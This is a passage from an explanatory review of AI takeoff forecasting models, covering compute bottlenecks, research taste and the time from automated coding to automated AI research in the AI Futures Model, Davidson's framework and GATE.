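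But researchers may need experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of *near-frontier experiments*, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train frontier models. Each computation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still put a growing share of their budgets into research compute, as one would expect if labour couldn't replace the experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even a hundredfold increase in labour would not speed up research without more experiments.

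The estimates give opposite answers because they rest on different views of what researchers buy when they buy compute, and the data are too weak to show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

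Their second regression has a more serious problem than noise. It controls for training compute, but they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three. With that control included, the estimate of σ depends only on whether the number of employees moved with prices, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence about whether more labour would help. The overlap also weakens one of their arguments against the first version, which is that adding training compute as a control should not have changed the answer if that version were right. Because the two compute series are the same up to scale, adding the control could easily change the answer even then.

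Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The two sources may define research and training differently. An error that stayed the same every year would cancel out of the regressions, but a ratio that changed over a decade would not. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to help settle the question by publishing what they spend on experiments over time and by research area.

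A value of σ below 1 would matter even more after AI had automated all of research. Whitfill and Wu show that compute would then cap the gains from extra AI labour. Progress could accelerate without limit only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved (a negative β in the growth law introduced earlier), which they find implausible.

### Why Forethought expects a weaker bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It responds to researchers at Epoch AI, who had used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. If compute and labour are weighted equally, that estimate would limit research on fixed compute to about six times its current speed, even with unlimited superintelligent labour.

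Forethought gives several reasons not to trust factory data here. Economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research would change it by orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use what they have most of. Reorganising might take a factory years, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

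Better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments with the same compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many at the same level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with the labour. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays fixed because the frontier moves too. Forethought answers that the world can run far fewer of them than ten years ago, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, because then no number of new researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. With a σ of 0.5, new researchers could have made up for at least some of the loss, so a fairly strong bottleneck remains possible.

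Experiments that need less compute add less to the initial speedup from automated coding. The laboratory's algorithms are no more efficient on the day an SC arrives than they were the day before, and the compute savings build up only as the new coders help to find improvements.

Forethought also argues that any ceiling below 10, including the lower ones in the table, is implausible given everything a laboratory could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping them early. But the two sides disagree about how much those measures would help, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. It also notes that factory data can show the effect of more workers but never of much smarter ones. That is a good reason to expect more from a SAR than the data imply, but not from a system whose only advantage is in coding.

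Forethought gives roughly the most weight to the argument that a laboratory may be able to improve its AI without compute-heavy experiments. For example, it could extrapolate from small experiments or build better software around a finished model, though Forethought offers these only as possibilities. Compute would then hold progress back only if every route to better AI depended on it.

Forethought adds that, within its preferred range, the exact value of σ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula already gives a threefold difference with a thousand times the labour, when research goes 32 times faster at σ = 1 and only 10 times faster at σ = 0.83. That difference would turn a four-month step into a year. Forethought concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more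 hardware.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

More chips would relieve a compute shortage but would not necessarily make any single experiment finish sooner. Suppose each experiment takes a week to code and a week to run, and researchers need its result before they can design the next one. They can complete 26 experiments a year. Instant coding would raise that to 52, but more coders or chips would not raise it further unless researchers found a way to shorten the runs or skip some of them.

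Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat compute and time as separate obstacles. They call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might let them extrapolate others. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence about time constraints. The longest wait seems to be for training runs, which can take three months or more. A laboratory could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use better algorithms to reach a given capability with less training, but it is unclear how much either would help. If the gap between automated coding and automated AI research were four months, it would leave time for only one three-month run.

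Economic models usually represent the difficulty of working in parallel as a penalty for duplicated effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress ten times as fast. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but a large enough workforce can reach any speed. The paper leaves bottlenecks in compute for experiments to future research.

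Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that with today's tools, a project can absorb only so much effort at once. For example, however many of today's engineers join a project to double a robot factory's productivity, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls whatever raises this limit *parallelization technology*. This could be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time, or software that lets a large team of AI agents divide up a project. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that the technology can coordinate.

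Trammell sees two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some training computations can't start until earlier ones finish. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and learn from one another's results. According to *Brooks's law*, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites, the communication a human team needs grows with the square of its size. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people, while a team of a thousand has almost half a million. AI researchers should find coordination easier, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase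 in how many can work together, after which coordination would again limit the size of the team.

After AI automates research, progress depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the limit never matters and the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly, but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates without bound, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell doesn't say which is most likely. He thinks the limit seldom mattered when researchers were the scarcer input, and that hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

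Trammell writes about fully automated research, but the limit could matter earlier. If the people in a laboratory with an SC can think of only a few dozen worthwhile experiments a week, there will be no useful work for most of the SC's labour.

The limit would not apply in the same way to better research taste. Trammell treats taste as a separate way automation could speed up research, because one AI that makes better choices can benefit from them without a larger team. He also mentions diversity of thought, which AI models currently lack. Without it, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

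Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would record how much progress each group made and at what size the extra agents began to duplicate work or interfere with each other. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far the limit moved. They would have to distinguish the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem as the easy improvements run out. NanoGPT experiments are also small and quick, so the result could make research on frontier models look easier to parallelize than it is.

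### An unfinished simulation of the queue

*Pseudocode for the model*, a draft document linked to a code repository called takeoff_modeling_v2, describes a way to simulate these constraints at the level of individual experiments. The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own design, programming, running and analysis times and expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ten research teams represent the whole company. Each team can design, program or analyze only one experiment at a time, but it can have up to three running at once.

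When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the company's algorithms become more efficient and its AI improves. The better AI then speeds up design, programming and analysis according to a schedule the modeller sets by hand. It does not make the experiments themselves run faster, although better monitoring can reduce the time spent running them.

Suppose each experiment takes two weeks of a team's work and two weeks to run, and the team can run at most three at once. At first the team completes one experiment every two weeks. If AI made the team's work instantaneous, it would complete three every two weeks. Automating everything except the run would therefore at most triple the pace. The draft acknowledges that the limit of three should probably rise over time, so the particular figure means little.

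The draft represents taste by a number T. A team draws T experiments at random from the pool and starts the best of them. With T = 1, the choice is random. With T = 9, the chosen experiment is on average at the 90th percentile of the pool, and with T = 99, at the 99th. Better taste can therefore keep raising the value of each experiment after faster coding has stopped raising the number of experiments, though each further percentile near the top requires a larger increase in T.

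"Best" here means the largest gain per week of the team's own work, ignoring how long the experiment takes to run. Ignoring run time makes sense while labour is scarce. Once AI has reduced the labour needed to almost nothing, run time is the main constraint left, and a team that ignores it will fill its three places with slow experiments. The draft lists this as something to fix. Its introduction and conclusions are still empty, and it reports no forecast.

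## How does the AI Futures Model put research taste into equations?

The AI Futures Model doesn't follow individual experiments. It treats a laboratory's research as a few quantities that feed into one another, and it keeps coding separate from research taste. It can therefore represent a laboratory whose AI writes all the code but chooses experiments no better than an average researcher. In the version that AI Futures Project published in December 2025, the simulation goes round the same loop again and again:

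1. Coding labour and experiment compute determine *experiment throughput*, the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments.
2. Throughput multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
3. Research effort raises software efficiency, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
5. Higher effective compute brings better AI coders and better AI taste, which start the next round.

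The gap runs from the automated coder (AC), which can replace the coding staff, to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also has the research taste of the best human researchers. Its length depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. AI 2027 combined the last two into a single guess about how many years humans would need to close the gap.

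Kwa wrote out the equations after talking with two of the developers for about an hour. His summary is in the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a repost of the December announcement.

### From coding labour to finished experiments

The model divides coding into many tasks. AI can do a task once effective compute passes that task's threshold, and it keeps getting more efficient at the task afterwards. The laboratory divides its human and AI coders among the tasks as well as it can, but extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 1/3.

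With that elasticity, the earlier formula for coding speedups implies that most of the increase in total coding output comes as AI takes over the last few tasks. If AI does half the tasks at no cost and people concentrate on the rest, output rises by a factor of 2.8. The factor is 32 when AI does 90% of the tasks and 1,000 when it does 99%.

As a penalty for working in parallel, the model raises total coding labour L to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times the labour is worth as much as coding ten times faster. Experiment compute K also has diminishing returns, with a median exponent of 0.65. Throughput X combines the two in a constant-elasticity function:

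X = [α × (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with a median ρ of −0.155.

This ρ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Forethought considers most likely. The weight α on compute matters at least as much. If K and L both equal 1 today, unlimited coding labour reduces the second term to zero, so throughput is α^(1/ρ). Lifland told AXRP that he thought the model gives an uplift of about 15 from unlimited coding labour, which implies an α of about 0.66. Equal weights on compute and labour would give an uplift of about 90.

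The developers are very unsure about this ceiling. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2.0 to 201 times. The table applies the formula to both ends of that interval and to Lifland's figure, using today's compute and the median values of the other parameters.

| Coding labour | Equivalent coding speed | Throughput if the ceiling is 2 | If it is 15 | If it is 201 |
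|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 1.4 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 1.6 | 5.2 | 19 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 15 | 201 |

Throughput approaches its ceiling very slowly. In the middle column, even a million times the coding labour gives only about a third of the throughput that unlimited labour would. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that superhuman coders (SCs) would make writing code about a hundred times faster, and gave them a multiplier of 5. The newer formula gives a multiplier of 3.5 for the same coding speed.

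An AC is weaker than an SC. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which describes the August version of the model, gives a coding uplift of 32 in the median case when the AC arrives. If that figure measures total coding labour, it corresponds to a coding speed of 5.7, which multiplies throughput by only 1.7 on today's compute. More chips would make the extra labour somewhat more useful, but automated coding still wouldn't transform the pace of research by itself, so most of any very large speedup has to come from research taste.

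The formula can also be checked against the polls behind AI 2027. Under the formula, cutting compute to a tenth while keeping the same coders reduces throughput to about 36% of its former level. This is close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for frontier laboratories, and well below the 60% from their small Slack poll.

Kwa doubts that a function of this kind stays valid at such extreme values. The developers estimated its parameters by asking how research would change if people had, say, ten times the compute. Throughput could rise further than the table suggests if a superhuman researcher learned to run each experiment with less compute, or if AI coders coordinated well enough to avoid much of the penalty for parallel work. Lifland agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for AI and human labour.

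The model also divides compute between training, experiments and AI coders in proportions that don't respond to what is scarce. Kwa asked why it doesn't choose the best division. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, replied that "best" is hard to define. A laboratory that wanted the strongest possible model at the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments and then switch entirely to training, but such a yearly deadline seemed unnatural to him. He suspected that the model's fixed division isn't the most productive one. A laboratory that divided its compute better would make faster progress than the model predicts.

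### A multiplier on every experiment

The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. In between, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5. The figure of 3.7 comes mostly from surveys of people who know such researchers.

Research effort R is simply taste times throughput:

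R = T × X.

A laboratory that doubles its taste gets twice as much out of every experiment, so its research effort doubles. Doubling effort through coding alone would take about a hundred times the coding labour, according to the middle column of the table. This is why Lifland expects any very fast takeoff to come mainly from taste.

AI taste rises with effective compute E. Every tenfold increase in E moves the AI the same number of standard deviations up the human scale, and every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Taste is therefore a power of effective compute:

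T = constant × E^m, with m = 0.248 in the median case.

In the AI Futures Model, AI research taste grows as a power of effective compute. Ten times the effective compute multiplies taste by 1.8, and doubling taste takes about 16 times the effective compute. The developers based the exponent partly on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields.

AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses, and the laboratory's taste is the average over everyone's choices, human and AI. With human researchers only, the average is 1.09, because a few people with excellent taste pull it above the median. An AI with a taste of 1 replaces every researcher below the median, but this raises the average only to 1.23, a gain of 12%, because those researchers' choices contributed least. An AI with a taste of 2 raises the average to 2.02, and from then on the laboratory's taste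 is practically the same as the AI's. AI taste therefore has little effect on research in the model until it is well above a typical researcher's.

Kwa questioned the use of an average. The best few researchers in a laboratory probably contribute more than their share of the headcount, because they can set the direction for everyone else. Lifland replied that the simplest improvement would be to replace the mean with something else, which the team had meant to do but hadn't got to in time. A faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls. He added that the model ignores any benefit from combining human and AI taste.

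The direction of the error depends on the stage. If the best humans already direct the whole laboratory, its present taste is much higher than 1.09, and an AI that has better taste than most of the staff but not the leaders adds less than the model predicts. The laboratory would benefit little from AI taste until the AI rivalled its best people, close to the end of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the power law holds once AI is better than any human. Kwa says he has no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, if one could exist, would have ideas 3.7³ ≈ 50 times as good. Lifland replies that the full model limits taste, so at high levels it grows more slowly than this formula predicts. For the human range, he cites a survey with 12 responses, which he says to take with a huge grain of salt. It compared the rise in taste per standard deviation from the 90th percentile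 to the top with the rise per standard deviation from the median to the top. The ratio was 1.01 for an imagined population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one of 100, so taste seems to rise at a steady rate up to the best humans.

This gives some support for using the power law between the AC and the SAR, where AI research taste rises through the human range, but hardly any for extrapolating beyond the SAR, which forecasts of superintelligence depend on.

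Another participant in the discussion argues that taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, rather than a general ability. Researchers learn these rules from experiments they have run or read about. On this view, the rules go out of date as research moves to unfamiliar settings, such as much larger models. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a good start, but wouldn't keep its taste current.

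The model includes part of this, because experiments raise software efficiency, which indirectly raises taste. But in the model, taste never goes out of date. If the objection is right, taste would go out of date fastest during a takeoff, when research moves fastest, and the AI would need a steady supply of new results to maintain it. Compute for experiments would then limit taste as well as throughput, and taste would lose much of its special role in the model.

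### How far an automated coder has to climb

The size of the gap depends heavily on the AC's starting taste. Kokotajlo's check of his own December settings gives a rough estimate of that taste. Under those settings, AI matches the taste of the median researcher in May 2030, when it has made coding about ten times faster. The AC arrives in about 2029, so it would start at or slightly below a taste of 1.

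If it starts at T₀, the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that it needs to match the top researcher is

log₁₀(3.7 / T₀) / 0.248.

An AC with the taste of the median researcher needs 2.3 tenfold increases, while one that starts at 2 needs 1.1. These figures are illustrative, not outputs of the model, because they ignore the model's limits on taste.

The growth law from earlier shows how much research this would take. Lifland calls the total research effort over time the *research stock*. Each tenfold increase in software efficiency requires the stock to grow by a factor of 10^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The median β is 0.315, so ten times the software efficiency takes about twice the research stock. The requirements below assume that the laboratory gets no more training compute and improves through software alone.

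| Taste when the AC arrives | Increase in effective compute | Increase in research stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median researcher) | 200 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 12 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 3.7 (top researcher) | None | None |

If taste starts at 1, the laboratory has to do more than four times as much further research as it did in its whole history up to the AC, compared with about 30% as much if taste starts at 3. The bottom row corresponds to the 15% chance in AI 2027 that an AI capable of automating coding can already do the research.

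Converting these distances into time requires assuming a growth rate. Suppose effective compute would grow tenfold a year without further acceleration. An AC with a taste of 1 would then become a SAR in 2.3 years, and one with a taste of 2 in 1.1 years. If automation tripled the pace, the times would be about nine months and four months. A four-month gap is therefore possible in this framework, but only with both good starting taste and a large speedup. Growth in training compute would shorten the time from AC to SAR, because taste depends on effective compute and not on software alone.

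In the August update, Lifland raised his estimate of the top researcher's taste slightly, from 3.7 to 4, and now expects AI taste to improve somewhat faster.

### When taste alone can make progress accelerate

Better research taste produces better software, which in turn improves taste. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a *taste-only singularity*, in which each doubling of uplift takes less time than the last once AI has automated all of AI research, even if the laboratory gets no more compute and its coding stops improving.

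In the median case, doubling taste requires about four doublings of software efficiency, because 1/0.248 is about 4. By the end of those four doublings, ideas have become 2.4 times harder to find. The laboratory has only twice the research effort to find them with. The next doubling of taste therefore takes 2.4/2 = 1.2 times as long as the last. In general, the ratio of successive doubling times is

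b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2.

If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, b is below 1, and the loop accelerates. In the median case m is smaller than β, so progress from taste alone gradually slows. The uncertainty is large, however, and b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations.

AI 2027 used a different parameter for the same feedback and set it to different values in different places. These values imply a b of 0.64 or 0.78, so each doubling takes roughly a quarter to a third less time than the last. Only 17% of the newer model's simulations have a b below 0.7. AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to the newer model's lower estimate of how quickly AI gains taste. It considers its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive, meaning that the estimate favours a fast takeoff.

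In these equations, b also can't go below 0.5, because even if ideas never got harder to find, doubling research effort could at best halve the time to the next doubling. If b were 0.5 and the first doubling took a year, the next ones would take six months, three months and so on, and the equations would give infinite speed after two years. The model's limits on taste prevent this.

A taste-only singularity matters much less for the step from AC to SAR than for what follows. Going from a taste of 1 to 3.7 takes fewer than two doublings, so progress has little time to accelerate. The model's next milestone, the *superintelligent AI researcher*, must exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median. Under the power law, that means a taste of about 50, the value Kwa finds hard to judge, and reaching it takes almost four more doublings. The table shows how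 long both steps take under the same simplified equations, as multiples of the first doubling time.

| Climb in taste | Time if b = 1.2 | Time if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3.7 (SAR) | 2.1 first doublings | 1.6 first doublings |
| From 1 to 50 (superintelligent AI researcher) | 9.2 first doublings | 2.9 first doublings |

Moving from a slowing loop to a strongly accelerating one shortens the gap by about a fifth, but cuts the whole climb to less than a third of its length. The AC's starting taste and the initial pace of research affect the gap more. A forecaster could therefore expect a short gap without believing in a software singularity, or a long gap despite believing in one if the first doubling took years.

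### The forecasts of December 2025

The published forecasts mostly give the time from the AC to superintelligence, which includes both the gap and the time from automated AI research to superintelligence. In the model, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. AI Futures Project warns that the model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

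| AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's overall median was shorter, at a year and a half. Both distributions have long tails. Lifland told AXRP that his 80th percentile was probably about ten years, perhaps a bit more.

Lifland's median date for the AC was 2032, and his median for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2035, three years later. But his median time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The median dates are further apart because both distributions have long tails, and the median of a sum of such quantities is generally not the sum of their medians. An AI that matches top experts at nearly everything should normally arrive after one that matches top AI researchers,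 so Lifland's median for the gap between AC and SAR must be no more than about 1.25 years.

To compare the new model with AI 2027, AI Futures Project measured takeoff from the superhuman coder (SC) in both. The new model's median time from SC to superintelligence is longer, but it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median. (The same share of simulations have a taste-only singularity, but this appears to be a coincidence.) The new model also gives less probability to extremely fast and extremely slow takeoffs. AI 2027 held compute fixed, so a laboratory whose software progress stalled could be stuck for a very long time. In the new model, such a laboratory keeps getting more chips, so it eventually reaches superintelligence even when taste alone would not be enough.

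AI 2027's faster estimates look less extreme if the SC arrives early. Among simulations that reach the SC in 2027, 35% have a b lower than AI 2027's median parameters imply, compared with 17% of all simulations. Some parameters speed up research both before and after the SC, and the developers also assumed that fast gains in coding tend to go with fast gains in taste. An early SC would therefore be evidence for a fast takeoff, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argued less formally in AI 2027.

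A later AC leads to a slower takeoff in the model, because compute grows more slowly in the 2030s and beyond. In one run that Lifland's team reported in the discussion below the announcement, the AC arrives in January 2040 and superintelligence follows more than four years later. Kokotajlo isn't convinced by this pattern. He suspects that a late AC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because many chips would have accumulated by then and the first methods to reach the milestone would probably use them very inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

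### Why both authors expect a faster takeoff than their model

Lifland shortened the model's forecast mainly because the model leaves out automation of the hardware industry. AI could help to design chips, build factories and run much of the wider economy, all of which would increase the supply of compute. These changes take longer than improvements in software, but he thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. This is why he raised the chance of a takeoff within three years by 17 percentage points, but the chance of one within a year by only four.

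He also expects laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute. The throughput function holds the mix of research roughly constant, so it may overstate the bottleneck. This adjustment affects the gap between AC and SAR more directly than the hardware adjustment does, because a laboratory could begin the shift as soon as it had automated coding.

Lifland thinks correcting the mistakes and omissions he hasn't identified would probably make the model's predicted takeoff slower. Retraining time, which the model left out until August 2026, was one such omission. But he thought the reasons to expect a faster takeoff were stronger.

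Kokotajlo likewise took the model's output with his own parameters and moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end. He considers it the best existing model of automated AI research, but trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of the AC, because so few people have studied the subject. METR says that models this complex can be more accurate, but are also easier to overfit and more sensitive to modelling assumptions.

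Kokotajlo wanted to think more about limits on serial speed, among other things. The equations treat experiment compute as the scarce resource and leave out the delays when one experiment must wait for another's results. Including those delays would lengthen the shortest gaps between automated coding and automated AI research the most.

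## How do models treat the gap when they do not separate coding from research?

Some forecasters put all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, and AI can do more of them as its effective compute grows. Coding and research taste differ only in their position on that scale. The gap between automated coding and automated research is then the extra effective compute needed to get from one to the other, and its length in years depends on how quickly AI developers add that compute.

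Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used this approach to build the Full Takeoff Model, which covers the whole economy as well as AI research. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

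Davidson's gap can't be compared directly with the gap between a coding milestone and a research milestone, because its starting point of 20% is not the same as automated coding. He calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

### Ten thousand times the effective compute

Davidson's best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, training AGI would take 10³⁶ computing operations and training an AI that could do 20% of tasks would take 10³². AGI therefore needs 10,000 times the effective compute, or four orders of magnitude more. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, because the evidence is weak and points in different directions:

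- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which suggests about five orders of magnitude.
- In humans, a brain with 10% more computing power goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", Davidson gets about 120 points from a brain ten times as big, which seems enough to cross the gap. This suggests only one or two orders of magnitude.
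- The easier tasks might need training in which the AI thinks for seconds about each example, while the hardest need months. The gap would then be more than five orders of magnitude.
- Automating part of a job often means reorganising the rest of it. If that is difficult enough, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may be almost good enough to do them all, which makes the gap smaller.

None of this is evidence about AI research in particular. The point about training comes closest, since a choice of research direction can take months to show results.

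Davidson converts the distance into years by adding up growth in software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders would take eight years. A more careful simulation gives 12 years without help from AI and five years with it. When Davidson also varies the inputs at random, the median is 2.9 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The 80% interval for the research tasks is 1.6 to 14.6 years.

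The interval for research is longer even though Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. AI reaches 20% of research tasks sooner, when it still contributes little to its own improvement, so the interval includes more of the slow early period. Davidson's personal median for research tasks, which allows for deployment delays and sudden jumps in capability, is five years.

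Davidson's simulations give a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, and his best-guess settings give 2044. AI Futures Project puts the model's original prediction at 2040. The difference may come from an option that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, which Davidson says makes the best-guess date about five years earlier. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. AI Futures Project reports that updating the inputs moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

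The model represents the effect of automation on research with the same kind of formula as the earlier ones for coding. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With Davidson's best guess about how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, the most that automation could multiply output by is

1/(1 − x)³.

In Davidson's model, automating half the tasks would therefore speed up research by a factor of two to eight. But the model also reserves part of the work for physical compute, because neither people nor AI can replace the chips that run the experiments. So a shortage of compute can limit software progress in this model too.

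### GATE and the price of research

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds Davidson's idea of the gap into a model of the world economy. In the model, AI can do 10% of all labour tasks at the start of 2025. Once effective compute passes a threshold, every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5 operations. That figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI through comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

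*GATE* defines its gap as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run of early 2025, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, to full automation. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the default fraction is 0.55, so the gap is about six orders of magnitude, a hundred times bigger than Davidson's. Epoch AI reasons that AI might automate a substantial share of tasks within a decade, by which time training runs would reach about 10^30.5 operations at current growth rates. That would leave six orders of magnitude before full automation. The gap is therefore the difference between two rough guesses, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak.

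The paper is also somewhat ambiguous about where the gap begins. Its appendix measures the gap from 20% automation, but the equation measures it from the initial 10%. If the equation is right, going from 20% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude.

With its median settings, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project, which also describes both *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model as splitting AI research into tasks. This is true of Davidson's model, but the tasks in *GATE* are those of the economy as a whole. Software research is a matter of money:

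growth rate of S = θ × S^(−0.32) × I^0.14,

where S is software efficiency, I is annual spending on software research and θ is a constant. Epoch AI chose total spending so as not to have to track human and AI labour separately. Compute for experiments isn't a separate input either.

As a result, automated research has almost no special role in *GATE*. Doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only 10%. Once software has become ten times as efficient, the budget would have to be about 190 times as large to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. AI can speed up research by making the economy richer or by making further AI progress a more worthwhile investment, but the model has no term for AI that does the research itself. *GATE* therefore offers some information about when AI will be able to do everything, but very little about how automated coding would affect the time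 until then.

*GATE* also lets AI think for longer to make up for less training. With the default settings, 100,000 times as much thinking can replace about 300 times as much training. This brings full automation and the automation of easier tasks closer by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

### Research taste as a late task

Neither model has a parameter for research taste. A forecaster who thinks taste is unusually hard for AI to learn has to either place it among the last tasks to be automated or widen the gap, and both choices have odd consequences.

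*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's shorter summary of his work, says he interpolates between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks. Suppose for illustration that every tenfold increase in effective compute between 10³² and 10³⁶ adds 20 percentage points. If taste is the last 20% of research, AI will master everything else at 10³⁵ and will need ten times as much effective compute to master taste.

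That last step would be short, because Davidson's simulations accelerate so much near the end. Five years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years and computing power per dollar every 2.7 years. One year before, they double every 0.2 and 0.3 years. Together they would raise effective compute tenfold in just over four years at the earlier pace, but in about five months at the later one. (These are medians from different simulations, and the calculation ignores growth in spending, so it is only rough.)

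In a model that puts coding and research on one scale, whichever skill the forecaster places last will seem to be automated quickly. This is reasonable if research taste improves with effective compute in the same way as other skills, because an AI that does most of the research can then speed up its own progress on the rest. But if taste depends on something the AI's other work can't speed up, the final step looks short only because the model puts taste on the same scale as everything else.

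Davidson found that if the requirement for AGI stays fixed, widening the gap makes AGI arrive sooner. A wider gap lowers the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks, so useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. A modeler who widened the gap because they thought research taste was hard to automate would therefore get an earlier date for fully automated research.

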